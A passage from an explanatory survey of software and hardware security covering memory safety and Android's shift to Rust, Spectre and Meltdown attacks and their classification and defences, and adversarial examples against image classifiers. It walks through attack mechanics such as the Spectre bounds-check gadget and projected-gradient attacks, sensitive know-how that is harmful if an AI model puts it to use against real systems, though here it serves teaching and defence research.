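Format string flaws did nearly disappear. C's printing functions take a *format string*, a template for displaying values. If a programmer passes a user's text as the template, an attacker can put directives in it that read or write memory. Researchers found many of these flaws after the first public exploit in 1999, but by 2012 new reports had dropped to almost zero. The flaws were easy to spot and usually trivial to repair. The programmer supplies a fixed template and passes the user's text as a value, much as in a parameterised query. Overflows on the stack and heap had no such easy repair and still made up about 90% of the memory errors that attackers exploited. Both groups had well-documented exploits, so the difficulty of repair is the more likely reason their outcomes differed.

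The Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages around 2019, when memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. Google (2024) attributes the decision to the rising cost and complexity of managing these errors. Counts of them were therefore part of the argument, but similar counts had been available for years without leading to a change of language.

Android's developers also had Rust, which was not available to earlier C programmers. Rust offers control similar to that of C and C++, and its compiler checks before the program runs that no reference outlives the object it refers to. This avoids most of the run-time overhead of temporal safety. Array accesses still need bounds checks at run time unless the compiler can show that they are unnecessary. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, calls Rust a direct alternative to C and C++, whereas Java and Kotlin,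 the other safe languages in Android, could not simply replace them in low-level code.

### Why changing only new code is enough

Android's record since then is the best evidence that the change works on a large system:

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | |
| 2024 | under 50 | 24% |
| 2025 | | under 20% |

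The 2022 count comes from ThreatDown, which explains that Google counted flaws from Android's security bulletins, including those its own staff had found. The Hacker News (2025) reports fewer than 50 for 2024. Google had projected 36 for that year, based on the 27 in its bulletins up to September.

Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Google's explanation is that flaws become rarer as code gets older, because people find and fix them. If the average flaw lasts λ years, the share that remains after t years is

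e^(−t/λ)

Google uses an average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years for its own projects. At that rate, e^(−2), or about 13.5%, of the original flaws remain after five years, so five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. With the longer lifetimes from a study of open-source software, the factor is 3.4.

A simplified example shows why this matters. Suppose programmers add 100 memory flaws a year, all in new code. Let F be the number of flaws in the system and a the number added each year. Then

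dF/dt = a − F/λ

With λ = 2.5, F settles at 250, where people fix flaws as fast as programmers add them. Now suppose the team writes four fifths of its new code in a safe language, so that a falls to 20. After t years, F is 50 + 200e^(−t/2.5):

| Years after the change | Flaws in the system | Flaws fixed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 100 |
| 1 | 184 | 74 |
| 2.5 | 124 | 49 |
| 5 | 77 | 31 |
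| 10 | 54 | 21 |

The number of flaws falls by more than two thirds in five years, even though the team rewrites no old code and still adds some unsafe code every year. Rewriting everything older than five years instead would have removed only about 34 of the 250 flaws, and the team would have kept adding new ones at the old rate.

In Google's more realistic simulation, the code base doubles every six years and the switch to safe languages takes ten years, but the number of flaws still drops while the amount of unsafe code grows. Android did even better than the simulation, and Google thinks this may be because it was also working to make the unsafe code safer.

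The decay depends on people continuing to find and fix flaws. The measured lifetimes also leave out undiscovered flaws, so neglected code may stay dangerous for much longer than the formula predicts.

The catalogue recorded when flaws entered the code and when people fixed them. These dates showed something a simple count could not, that most flaws were in new or recently changed code. Google published this finding for Android in 2021, after the switch had begun, so it cannot have prompted the decision. But it greatly reduced the estimated work, from rewriting billions of lines to writing new code in a different language.

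Rust does not rule out memory errors. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the compiler cannot verify. In 2025 Google found a buffer overflow in unsafe Rust in an image library, shortly before the flaw would have shipped. Vander Stoep counts this as one flaw in roughly 5 million lines, or 0.2 per million, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. One flaw is too few for a precise rate, and people have had more time to find flaws in the older code, but this is unlikely to explain a difference of several thousand times. The overflow would have been unexploitable because of an older kind of mitigation, in which Android's memory allocator had placed inaccessible pages around the buffer.

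Vander Stoep also reports that Rust changes spend about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and that developers undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. Google compared changes by overlapping groups of developers but did not assign the work at random, so some of the difference may come from which tasks people chose to do in Rust. Still, if new code in a safe language takes no more effort to write, the main reason for the long delay no longer applies to it.

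### The case for protecting old code

Much of the software on servers is old C and C++, and replacing it could take a decade or more. Erlingsson (2025), in *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software without Memory Safety*, argues that better mitigations could protect it much sooner. The aim is narrower than memory safety: attackers may still corrupt some data, but they should almost never gain full control of a program from a distance. Erlingsson would combine four measures:

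- **Stack integrity:** the compiler moves any variable that a pointer can reach off the stack, so that memory errors can't change return addresses.
- **Control-flow integrity:** calls through pointers can reach only functions of a compatible type.
- **Heap partitioning:** different kinds of object get separate regions of memory, which makes it harder to place an attacker's data where the program expects something else.
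- **Pointer integrity:** secret values make pointers hard to guess or forge.

Each of these measures is already used on a large scale somewhere. Windows 10, Android and Chrome, for example, now enforce forms of control-flow integrity, which no widely used system did in 2014. Developers could apply the measures by recompiling their programs, once compilers supported the combination well.

Erlingsson's main evidence is that successful remote attacks on Apple's client software have become rarer since Apple began deploying such defences in 2019, and that the market price of these attacks has risen sharply. The price is a useful sign because buyers have reason to pay more when working attacks are scarce. But it doesn't show how much each measure contributed, and Apple was also improving other protections. Erlingsson expects attackers to find gaps, such as in programs with a JavaScript interpreter,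 where corrupted input to the interpreter may be enough for an attack.

Google objects that mitigations impose a recurring burden and leave the underlying flaws in place. That is a good reason not to rely on them for new code, but it is little help to someone who has to run an old server program for another ten years.

### Memory tagging

Hardware can reduce the overhead of some of the missing checks. Arm's *Enable Memory Tagging Extension on Google Pixel 8* describes a lock-and-key scheme in which every 16 bytes of memory have a four-bit tag and each pointer has a matching one. The processor compares the two whenever the program reads or writes memory. Neighbouring objects get different tags, so an overflow into the next object fails. When the program frees memory and reuses it, the tag changes, so old pointers stop working.

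Four bits allow only 16 tags, so if the system picks tags at random, a bad pointer has about a 1 in 16 chance of matching. An attacker who can discover the tags doesn't have to guess. An overflow that stays inside a single object also goes undetected, because the whole object has the same tag. Tagging is therefore a mitigation, although it acts much earlier in an attack than canaries do.

The iPhone 17 has the most thorough version of memory tagging so far. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* (2025) combines tagging with heap partitioning and measures to keep the tags secret. Apple's in-house attackers worked on the design for five years. They tried to adapt older exploit chains to it and tested the newer vulnerabilities they thought most likely to survive, but they could not rebuild any of the chains.

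In May 2026 the security company Calif announced an exploit that worked on a Mac with the protection switched on. The data-only attack combined two vulnerabilities in the core of the operating system and gave an ordinary local user full control. The team found the flaws on 25 April and had a working exploit by 1 May, with help from Anthropic's AI model Mythos Preview. Later in the year, researchers also got past the protection on an iPhone, and Apple responded with an update, according to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update*. Apple had promised only to make attacks much more expensive, so a bypass does not contradict its claim. But the Mac exploit took a small team only about a week, and the defence had taken five years to build.

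Tagging is also far from universal. Google's *Arm Memory Tagging Extension (MTE)* notes that only some Android devices support it and that some of those leave it off by default. When Google's Pixel 11 came out in 2026, the developers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, found that tagging was disabled. They suspect that, to save money, Google removed most of the hardware that made tagging fast. Intel and AMD, whose processors run most PCs and servers, are working on a common specification for tagging, as Evangelista reports in *ChkTag*.

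Safe languages are spreading gradually too. By late 2025, Android had its first production driver in Rust, and Chromium's developers had replaced its parsers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions. The older flaws still turn up. RodHat's *Android 17 QPR2* (2026) reports that Google fixed 85 flaws in a December 2026 release. One could make a video decoder write outside its memory bounds, and another could corrupt memory in the software that handles calls. Either could let an attacker run code remotely, though Google knew of no attacks. A month earlier, Google had patched more than 200 Android vulnerabilities (Arghire, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). These totals are not broken down by type, so they can't be used to check whether the share of memory errors has stayed below 20%.

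## Speculative execution attacks: a classification that predicted new variants

A bounds check is supposed to stop a program from reading past the end of an array. In January 2018, *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues) showed that a processor may read past the end anyway before the check is complete, and that an attacker can find out what it read. Designers had assumed such reads were harmless because the processor discards the results.

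### Guessing ahead

A value can take several hundred clock cycles to arrive from main memory. If the program's next step depends on that value, a fast processor saves a checkpoint, guesses which way the program will go and continues along that path. This is called *speculative execution*. The processor keeps the results if the guess was right and returns to the checkpoint if it was wrong.

When a processor undoes the work it did on a wrong guess, the data it loaded stay in its cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Cached data are noticeably faster to read, so a program with a precise enough timer can tell what is in the cache.

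Kocher and colleagues' main example is two lines long:

```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

Suppose an attacker can choose `x`:

1. The attacker runs the code repeatedly with valid values of `x`, which trains the processor to expect the check to pass.
2. The attacker clears `array1_size` and `array2` from the cache, then supplies an `x` far beyond the end of `array1`.
3. While the processor waits for `array1_size`, it guesses that the check will pass and reads a secret byte at `array1[x]`.
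4. It uses the byte to choose a place in `array2`. If the byte is 65, it loads position 65 × 256 = 16,640.
5. The size arrives and the processor discards its work, but that piece of `array2` stays in the cache.
6. The attacker times a read at each of the 256 possible positions. The fast one gives away the byte.

Multiplying by 256 puts each possible value in a separate block of the cache. By repeating the attack with other values of `x`, the attacker can read the program's memory one byte at a time. The program has no bug in the usual sense. Kocher and colleagues carried out such attacks on Intel, AMD and Arm-based processors, and used JavaScript to read a browser's memory.

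The Spectre paper also described a second form, now usually called Spectre v2. Programs often jump to addresses they compute while running, and processors predict these addresses too. An attacker can train the predictor to make the victim program briefly run a snippet of its own code that the attacker has chosen. This resembles return-oriented programming, but it doesn't require a memory error.

Meltdown, a related attack, relies on a different flaw. In a Spectre attack, the attacker causes the victim to read a secret that it is allowed to read, but at the wrong moment. In Meltdown, the attacker's own program reads memory that belongs to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which it isn't allowed to read. The processor blocks the read and raises a fault, but vulnerable processors first pass the forbidden data to the next few instructions.

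### Filling the empty cells

New variants followed quickly, with confusing names. Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues (2018) found in *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* that "Spectre Variant 1.2" was a form of Meltdown. They reclassified the attacks by what makes the processor run instructions it later discards, which is a wrong prediction for Spectre and a fault for Meltdown.

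They then divided the Spectre attacks by the component that makes the prediction and by how the attacker trains it. Attackers can train a predictor from inside the victim's process or from another process. They can use the branch they want mispredicted, or a different branch that the predictor confuses with it because part of the address matches. The table shows the results for Intel processors. "New" marks combinations that nobody had demonstrated.

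| Where and how the attacker trains | Branch direction | Jump destination | Return address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's process, same branch | known | **new** | known |
| Victim's process, different branch | **new** | known | known |
| Other process, same address | **new** | known | known |
| Other process, different address | **new** | known | known |

A fourth kind of Spectre attack exploits the processor's guesses about whether a read depends on an earlier write. It does not need this sort of training, so it does not fit in the grid.

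Canella and colleagues tried the four attacks suggested by the empty cells, and all of them worked. They also divided Meltdown attacks by the type of fault and, for faults in memory access, by the permission that the attack bypasses, which led to two more attacks. One bypassed Intel's protection keys, which let a program restrict access to parts of its own memory. The other bypassed hardware instructions for checking array bounds and was the first Meltdown-type attack shown to work on AMD processors.

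This is a better result than the RISOS categories or the seven types of SQL injection produced. The classification showed researchers where to look, and its predictions could be tested. Some of them failed. For example, Canella and colleagues found no leak after alignment faults or invalid instructions, and could not get some of the jump-destination attacks to work on AMD and Arm.

Their negative results were less reliable. They tested division by zero, saw that the processor continued with a harmless 0, and concluded that no attack was possible. Researchers later found that on some processors, division by zero could leak data left in the divider, and Linux now performs a dummy division before it returns control to a user's program.

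A grid also has no column for a predictor that nobody knows about. In *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026), Fabian, Guarnieri and colleagues point out that attacks have repeatedly revealed previously unknown predictors, and that new processors add more. They also give a short program that leaks only when two kinds of wrong guess happen together.

### How the defences fared

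Canella and colleagues also tested the defences of the time, and most did not stop every variant they were meant for. Several blocked only one route for leaking the secret, usually the cache, so attackers could use another. Browser makers had made their timers less precise, but attackers can build timers in other ways. Even with a barrier instruction after the bounds check, the researchers leaked data on Intel and Arm processors through the component that caches address translations. They saw no leaks with *speculative load hardening*, in which the compiler adds instructions that make an address useless if the processor has guessed the wrong path.

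Finding the code to protect was difficult too. In April 2018 a tool reported 736 suspicious places in the Linux kernel, where developers had protected only about 15 array accesses. Many of the reports were false alarms. The number of protected places kept growing over the next year, though developers removed the protection from 13 places.

The costs that Canella and colleagues collected come from different benchmarks, so they allow only rough comparisons:

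| Defence | What it does | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel page-table isolation | hides kernel memory from user programs, against Meltdown | 0–2.6% |
| Retpoline | replaces computed jumps with returns that attackers cannot steer | 5–10% |
| Site isolation | gives each website its own process in Chrome | 10–13% more memory |
| IBRS | keeps less privileged code from influencing the kernel's jump predictions | 20–30% |
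| Speculative load hardening | makes addresses useless on wrong paths | 29–36% |
| Barriers at every branch | stops the processor guessing at branches | 62–75% |

With its default defences, Linux ran 7–16% slower on Intel processors and 3–4% slower on AMD ones. As with memory safety for C, the most thorough measures were among those that reduced performance the most.

### From variants to a property

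Microsoft's compiler inserted barriers where it found known bad patterns, but it missed many exploitable snippets. *SPECTECTOR* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2018) instead defined what a safe program is. Under *speculative non-interference*, the instructions a processor runs after a wrong guess must not reveal anything that the program's normal execution doesn't.

The definition assumes an attacker who sees which addresses the program accesses and which path it takes, but not the data themselves. Let σ and σ′ be two starting states that agree on everything public. Let N(σ) be what the attacker sees if the processor never guesses, and S(σ) what the attacker sees if it does. The program is safe if, for every such pair,

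N(σ) = N(σ′) ⇒ S(σ) = S(σ′)

In the bounds-check example, suppose `x` is out of bounds and two states, σ and σ′, differ only in the secret byte, which is 0 in σ and 1 in σ′. Without guessing, the check fails and the program reads neither array, so N(σ) = N(σ′). With a wrong guess, the program reads position 0 of `array2` in σ and position 256 in σ′. S(σ) and S(σ′) therefore differ, so the program is unsafe.

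Processor makers rarely publish how their branch predictors work. Guarnieri and colleagues proved that a checker doesn't need these details, because it is enough to assume that the predictor gets every branch wrong and that the processor runs ahead as far as it can each time. Their tool, Spectector, either proves a program safe under this model or finds a leak. They tested it on Kocher's 15 variants of the bounds-check attack, using different compilers and settings to produce 240 test programs. It found every leak that Kocher had reported, some subtle new ones, and unnecessary barriers that the compilers had added.

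The catalogue served here as a test set. The definition adapts non-interference, an established idea in security theory, and appeared less than a year after the first attacks. At first it covered only wrongly guessed branches, but Fabian and colleagues have since extended it to five kinds of speculation and 18 combinations of them. The main practical limit is program size. Canella and colleagues judged it infeasible to analyse large programs this way.

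A proof about a program also says little if the real processor leaks more than the model. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, therefore proposed a contract that divides the work between the two. The contract lists what the processor may reveal, and programmers keep secrets out of that list. If C(p, σ) is what the contract exposes when program p starts in state σ, and H(p, σ) is what an attacker can observe on the hardware, the processor satisfies the contract if, for all programs and all pairs of starting states,

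C(p, σ) = C(p, σ′) ⇒ H(p, σ) = H(p, σ′)

A contract that exposes less gives programmers less to do. Three of the contracts are:

| What the processor may reveal | Design that satisfies it | What programmers must do |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses and path, in normal execution | a simple processor that never guesses | keep secrets out of addresses and branches |
| The same, and also on wrongly guessed paths | an ordinary speculative processor | do the same for every wrong path |
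| Addresses, path and loaded values, in normal execution | a processor with speculative taint tracking | for sandboxed code, add ordinary bounds checks |

With *speculative taint tracking*, the processor marks data loaded on a guess and delays any operation that could leak it, which stops the bounds-check attack. But a program that encrypts messages has to load its secret key in normal execution, so the processor doesn't mark the key, and a later wrong guess can still leak it. Guarnieri and colleagues proved these results for a small model of a processor, not for a commercial one.

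### Testing real processors

*Revizor* (Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that tests commercial processors without knowledge of their designs. The tool generates short random programs and random inputs. It runs each program in a software model of the contract, then on the real processor, where it measures the traces left in the cache. It looks for two inputs that are indistinguishable under the contract but leave different traces on the processor.

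Consider this program, where `array1` starts at address 100 and `array2` at address 200:

```
z = array1[x]
if (y < 10)
    z = array2[y]
```

Suppose the contract exposes only the addresses that the program reads in normal execution. Two inputs both have x = 10, but y is 20 in the first and 30 in the second. Under the contract, both expose only a read at address 110. If the processor wrongly predicts that y is below 10, it also reads address 220 for the first input and 230 for the second. The traces differ, so the processor violates the contract.

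On an Intel processor, Revizor rediscovered the bounds-check form of Spectre within minutes, without a description of the attack. Oleksenko and colleagues then relaxed the contract to permit that leak and reran the tool with the relevant patch turned off, and it found the attack on reads and writes. When they permitted both leaks, it found a minor new variant. Tests with Revizor also showed that a write can change the cache before the processor is sure of it, which two proposed defences had assumed could not happen.

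An extended version tests for leaks between programs, the kernel and virtual machines (simulated computers that let several customers share a server). Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (*Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, 2025) ran nearly 30 million random programs on six Intel and AMD processors. They found all six known leaks that their set-up could detect and four new ones, with only two false alarms. The most serious let one virtual machine on an AMD processor read data that another had recently used. AMD issued mitigations for that leak and one other. It does not plan to fix the remaining two because it does not consider the data they expose sensitive, although it had stated in a white paper that its processors did not have leaks of that kind.

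The tool can also test patches, and it showed that a Linux patch developers had nearly adopted did not work. But Anderson's objection to tiger teams also applies to random testing, because a search that finds nothing does not prove that the processor is safe. When the researchers repeated successful searches, 4% of the runs missed the leak. They also did not test whether one program could train another's branch predictions, which is how Spectre v2 usually works.

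### Attacks from 2022 to 2026

Spectre v2 has caused most of the problems since then. The main defence is to isolate predictions, so that the behaviour of one program or virtual machine does not affect the processor's predictions for the kernel or another customer. Processor makers built this isolation into hardware, but attackers have bypassed it in several ways.

Some attacks exploited gaps in the isolation. In 2022, Branch History Injection used the processor's record of recent branches, which still influenced predictions across the boundary. VUSec, a research group in Amsterdam, later demonstrated a Spectre v2 attack on the Linux kernel running on Intel's newest processors, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Resurrect Spectre v2 Attack Against Intel CPUs*. In *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation*, Wikner (2024) found that an instruction meant to erase all jump predictions left some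 return predictions in place on certain Intel processors. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich used a timing flaw in Intel's hardware isolation to read password data from a fully patched Linux system, and Intel issued a fix, according to *Racing for Privilege* (2025), a summary of their talk published by Conference Intel, a site that covers security conferences.

Other attacks would work even if the isolation were perfect. VUSec's *Training Solo* (2025) presents practical attacks that get the kernel to train its own predictor and leak kernel memory at up to 17 kilobytes per second. The classification had identified this weakness about seven years earlier. When Canella and colleagues filled the first empty cell in the jump-destination column in 2018, they warned that clearing or dividing the predictor before the victim runs does not help if the victim does the training.

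In August 2026, Trujillo and Yan's *TONTOU* described an attack on the interval between cleaning the predictor and using it. An attacker sets a timer to interrupt the processor in that interval, and the code that handles the interrupt contaminates the predictions again. On an AMD processor with all default Spectre v2 defences on, this leaked 5.47 bytes per second, according to The Hacker News (2026). At that rate a megabyte takes about two days, but the researchers needed only the file of password hashes (scrambled passwords), which they got in five of ten attempts. They had told AMD and Intel about the attack in February, and the Linux fix dates from June. Intel responded that the behaviour resembled known scenarios, that it had seen no complete real-world attack on its processors, and that it planned no further guidance (Intel's *TONTOU*, 2026).

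A month later VUSec disclosed Branch Target Reuse, which attacks compilers that translate code while a program is running, such as those in browsers and the Linux kernel. It affects Intel, AMD and Arm processors, according to *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026). *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes* (Underhill, 2026) reports that it can obtain a Linux administrator's password hash within minutes.

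### Fixed in silicon, or managed

The lasting fix for the original Meltdown is for the processor to substitute a dummy value for the forbidden data, so that later instructions cannot leak it. AMD's processors already did this before anyone published the attack, and Intel adopted the change in its Whiskey Lake generation. Canella and colleagues turned off the software defence on one of these Intel processors and still could not read kernel memory. The software defence also predates Meltdown's publication, as its designers first proposed it against a different attack.

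However, the same Intel processor still leaked after other types of fault. Intel and AMD later built hardware fixes for several related attacks, but the AMD leaks of 2025 show that faults can still expose data in unexpected ways. Manufacturers have fixed individual Meltdown-type flaws in silicon but have not eliminated the possibility of others.

Spectre is harder to fix because the guessing itself is useful. Kocher and colleagues wrote in 2018 that sound solutions would need new processor designs and an agreed statement of what processors may leak. Contracts provide a way to write that statement, and the processor would enforce it. But no major manufacturer appears to have shipped a general-purpose processor with speculative taint tracking or a proof that it satisfies such a contract. The defences shipped so far are a mixture of isolation, barriers, compiler options and patches to particular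 pieces of code.

Researchers are still working on better designs. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) describes a way to check a processor design against a contract before manufacture. *SCHERI* (2026) proposes provably secure speculation for CHERI, an experimental kind of processor with built-in memory protection. The defence in *Triosecuris* (2026) may be the closest to existing products. Leatherman-Brooks, Hrițcu and colleagues combined speculative load hardening with hardware checks on jumps and returns, and proved that this protects against three of the four kinds of Spectre attack, but not the one on reads and writes.

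New processors are still vulnerable to Spectre. In August 2026, researchers showed that three commercial processor designs based on RISC-V, an open alternative to the Intel and Arm instruction sets, were vulnerable to all four kinds of Spectre attack in Canella and colleagues' classification. They read kernel memory on one design at 338 bytes per second. According to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026), the software defences developed for other processors do not carry over directly, so RISC-V developers will have to build much of their protection from scratch.

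## Adversarial examples: a clear definition without a solution

Research on speculative execution began with attacks and produced a precise definition of safety within a year. Research on adversarial examples had one early on, along with an automatic way to search for attacks, but more than a decade later it has no fix for the whole class of attacks. Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many of the published defences, put the number of papers at over 9,000 in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* and called the progress "very limited".

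In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues searched for small changes to correctly classified images that would make a neural network fail. They found that changes too slight for people to notice could turn the network's answer into almost anything. In Carlini's example, a classifier labels a photograph of a tabby cat correctly with 88% confidence, then labels it guacamole with 99% confidence after an invisible change.

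### The formal problem

Most of the research uses a simple rule, that no change to an image within a fixed distance may alter its label. Let f be the classifier, x an image, y its correct label and δ the attacker's change. The classifier is robust on x if

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The expression ‖δ‖∞ means the largest change to any single number in the image, and ε is the attacker's budget. The usual test uses a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, and this budget allows a red value of 120 to become anything from 112 to 128. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 values, and the attacker may change all of them at once. With up to 17 choices for each value, a single photograph has up to about 10^3780 permitted versions.

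Nobody can check them all, but an attacker who knows the model can search efficiently. Training a network means adjusting its parameters to reduce the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. An attacker holds the parameters still and adjusts the image to increase the loss. The standard method is *projected gradient descent*:

1. Calculate the gradient, which gives the direction in which to move each value to raise the loss.
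2. Move every value a small step in that direction, for example by 2/255.
3. If a value has moved more than 8/255 from the original, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat, often hundreds of times.

A pixel's red value might rise from 120 to 122, 124, 126 and then 128, where it stays. Carlini contrasts this with a compiled C++ program, where people have to find the bugs one by one.

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Most of the field's early trouble came from weak attacks, which make this number too high because they miss adversarial examples that a better attack would find.

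### Ten detectors, nine defences and thirteen more

By 2017 researchers had tried many ways to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly, mostly without success, and some had turned to detecting and rejecting them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know there was a detector. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

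One method trained a network to recognise adversarial examples as an extra category. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks aimed at the undefended network. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack on the defended network, it succeeded every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger on average. The detector had learned to recognise the output of one attack, much as a malware scanner learns the signature of a known virus.

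The strongest of the ten methods ran the classifier several times with some of its units randomly switched off and rejected images on which the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They worked out that their loss function was hard to optimise, wrote a different one and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes to the images had to be about five times larger than before, but people still could not see them. If the designers had tried only the first attack, they could honestly have reported that their defence withstood an informed attacker.

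*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to resist attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, which made the gradient useless to an attacker but did not remove the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven completely and the other partly.

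Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient gives an attacker no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran the encoding normally to get the classifier's answer, but used a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient. For defences that altered images at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The designers of one such defence had said that an attack covering more of the random choices was "computationally impossible".

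Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined whether better testing had solved the problem. Designers had tested almost none of their new defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen peer-reviewed defences from leading conferences and defeated every one. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not show that every defence of the period was weak.

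The table gives some results from the 2018 and 2020 papers, all with a budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | What it does | Robust accuracy in the designers' tests | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns brightness into ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | also trains on attacked images | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | alters the image's size and position | 32.8% | 0% |
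| PixelDefend | moves each image towards a more typical one | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | keeps only the strongest signals in each layer | 50% | 0.16% |

### Why the original tests misled

The designers of k-Winners-Take-All deliberately made the gradient useless, but tested their defence mainly with attacks that follow the gradient or borrow examples from a different network. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 random points around each image, which smoothed out the jumps that had made the gradient useless. They needed no new techniques to break any of the thirteen defences. They thought the fault lay in testing, because designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

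Complicated defences were especially easy to misjudge. One combined three networks and four scores with a lot of randomness, and standard attacks failed against it. But its answers varied so much that it got unaltered images wrong 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image until it made a mistake. Another ended by taking an exponential and then a logarithm. These cancel out mathematically, but rounding errors made the gradient unstable, and removing the step let attacks succeed.

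Athalye and colleagues listed several signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- a single large step works better than many small ones;
- attackers who know less about the model do better than those who know everything;
- some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.

Each of these results is impossible if the attack is working properly. For example, an attacker with full knowledge of the network can always ignore that knowledge, so should never do worse than an attacker without it. Yet in the published results for thermometer encoding, the strongest version kept 80% accuracy against its designers' full-access attack, but only 67% against examples made for a different network.

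These methods can all show that a test is bad, but no list of them can show that it is good enough. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each attack has to suit the particular defence.

### Adversarial training

Two of the nine ICLR defences did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy that either claimed. Both were forms of *adversarial training*, in which a network learns from attacked images with their correct labels. Madry and colleagues' version, the stronger of the two, chooses the network's parameters θ to solve

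min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where L is the loss and the average is over the training images. The inner part finds the worst permitted change to each image, and the outer part adjusts the network to do well even then. In practice, the trainer approximates the inner part with a few steps of projected gradient descent, updates the network and generates new attacks on the updated version. A fixed collection of adversarial examples would not do the same job, because the network could learn to recognise that collection.

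Adversarial training was proposed soon after the problem was identified. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a fast way to generate adversarial examples and used it to train a network. Madry and colleagues' main change was to train against a much stronger attack. Adversarial training therefore did not come from the papers that broke other defences, but those papers showed that it was worth keeping when most of the alternatives were not.

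Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a better attack might find changes that the training missed. The evidence for it is that its results have fallen only slightly as attacks have improved. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% robust accuracy for Madry and colleagues' network, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now gives 44.04%. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes in a review of older defences that the protection does not carry over to other kinds of change and works less well as models grow.

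Adversarial training also takes about nine times as much compute per training step as normal training when it uses the usual ten attack steps per image, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Faster versions exist but are less reliable. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in half of its training runs. With a safeguard added, it completed all four runs without collapsing and reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10, 0.46 points better than the best previous fast method. A slower method that uses several times as much compute still did better.

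Robust networks also make more mistakes on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench with undefended ones. When the two had exactly the same architecture, the defended model was on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the average gap was 14 points. These comparisons use published figures from different training set-ups, so some of the gap may have other causes, but it appears on every dataset Bunzel examined.

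### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* provides a proof of robustness to small changes. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If an attacker changes the image slightly, the noisy copies of the new image largely overlap with those of the old one, so the vote cannot change much.

Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible noisy copies vote for the winning label. If the attacker moves the image by a total distance r, the share that votes for that label is still at least

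Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The label therefore cannot change as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Here r is ordinary straight-line distance, which adds up the changes to all the values, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the guarantee extends to a distance of about 0.58. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the standard budget, moves it by about 1.74, which is outside the guarantee. The guarantee covers changes of up to about 2.7/255 to every value. More noise would extend it but make the images harder to classify.

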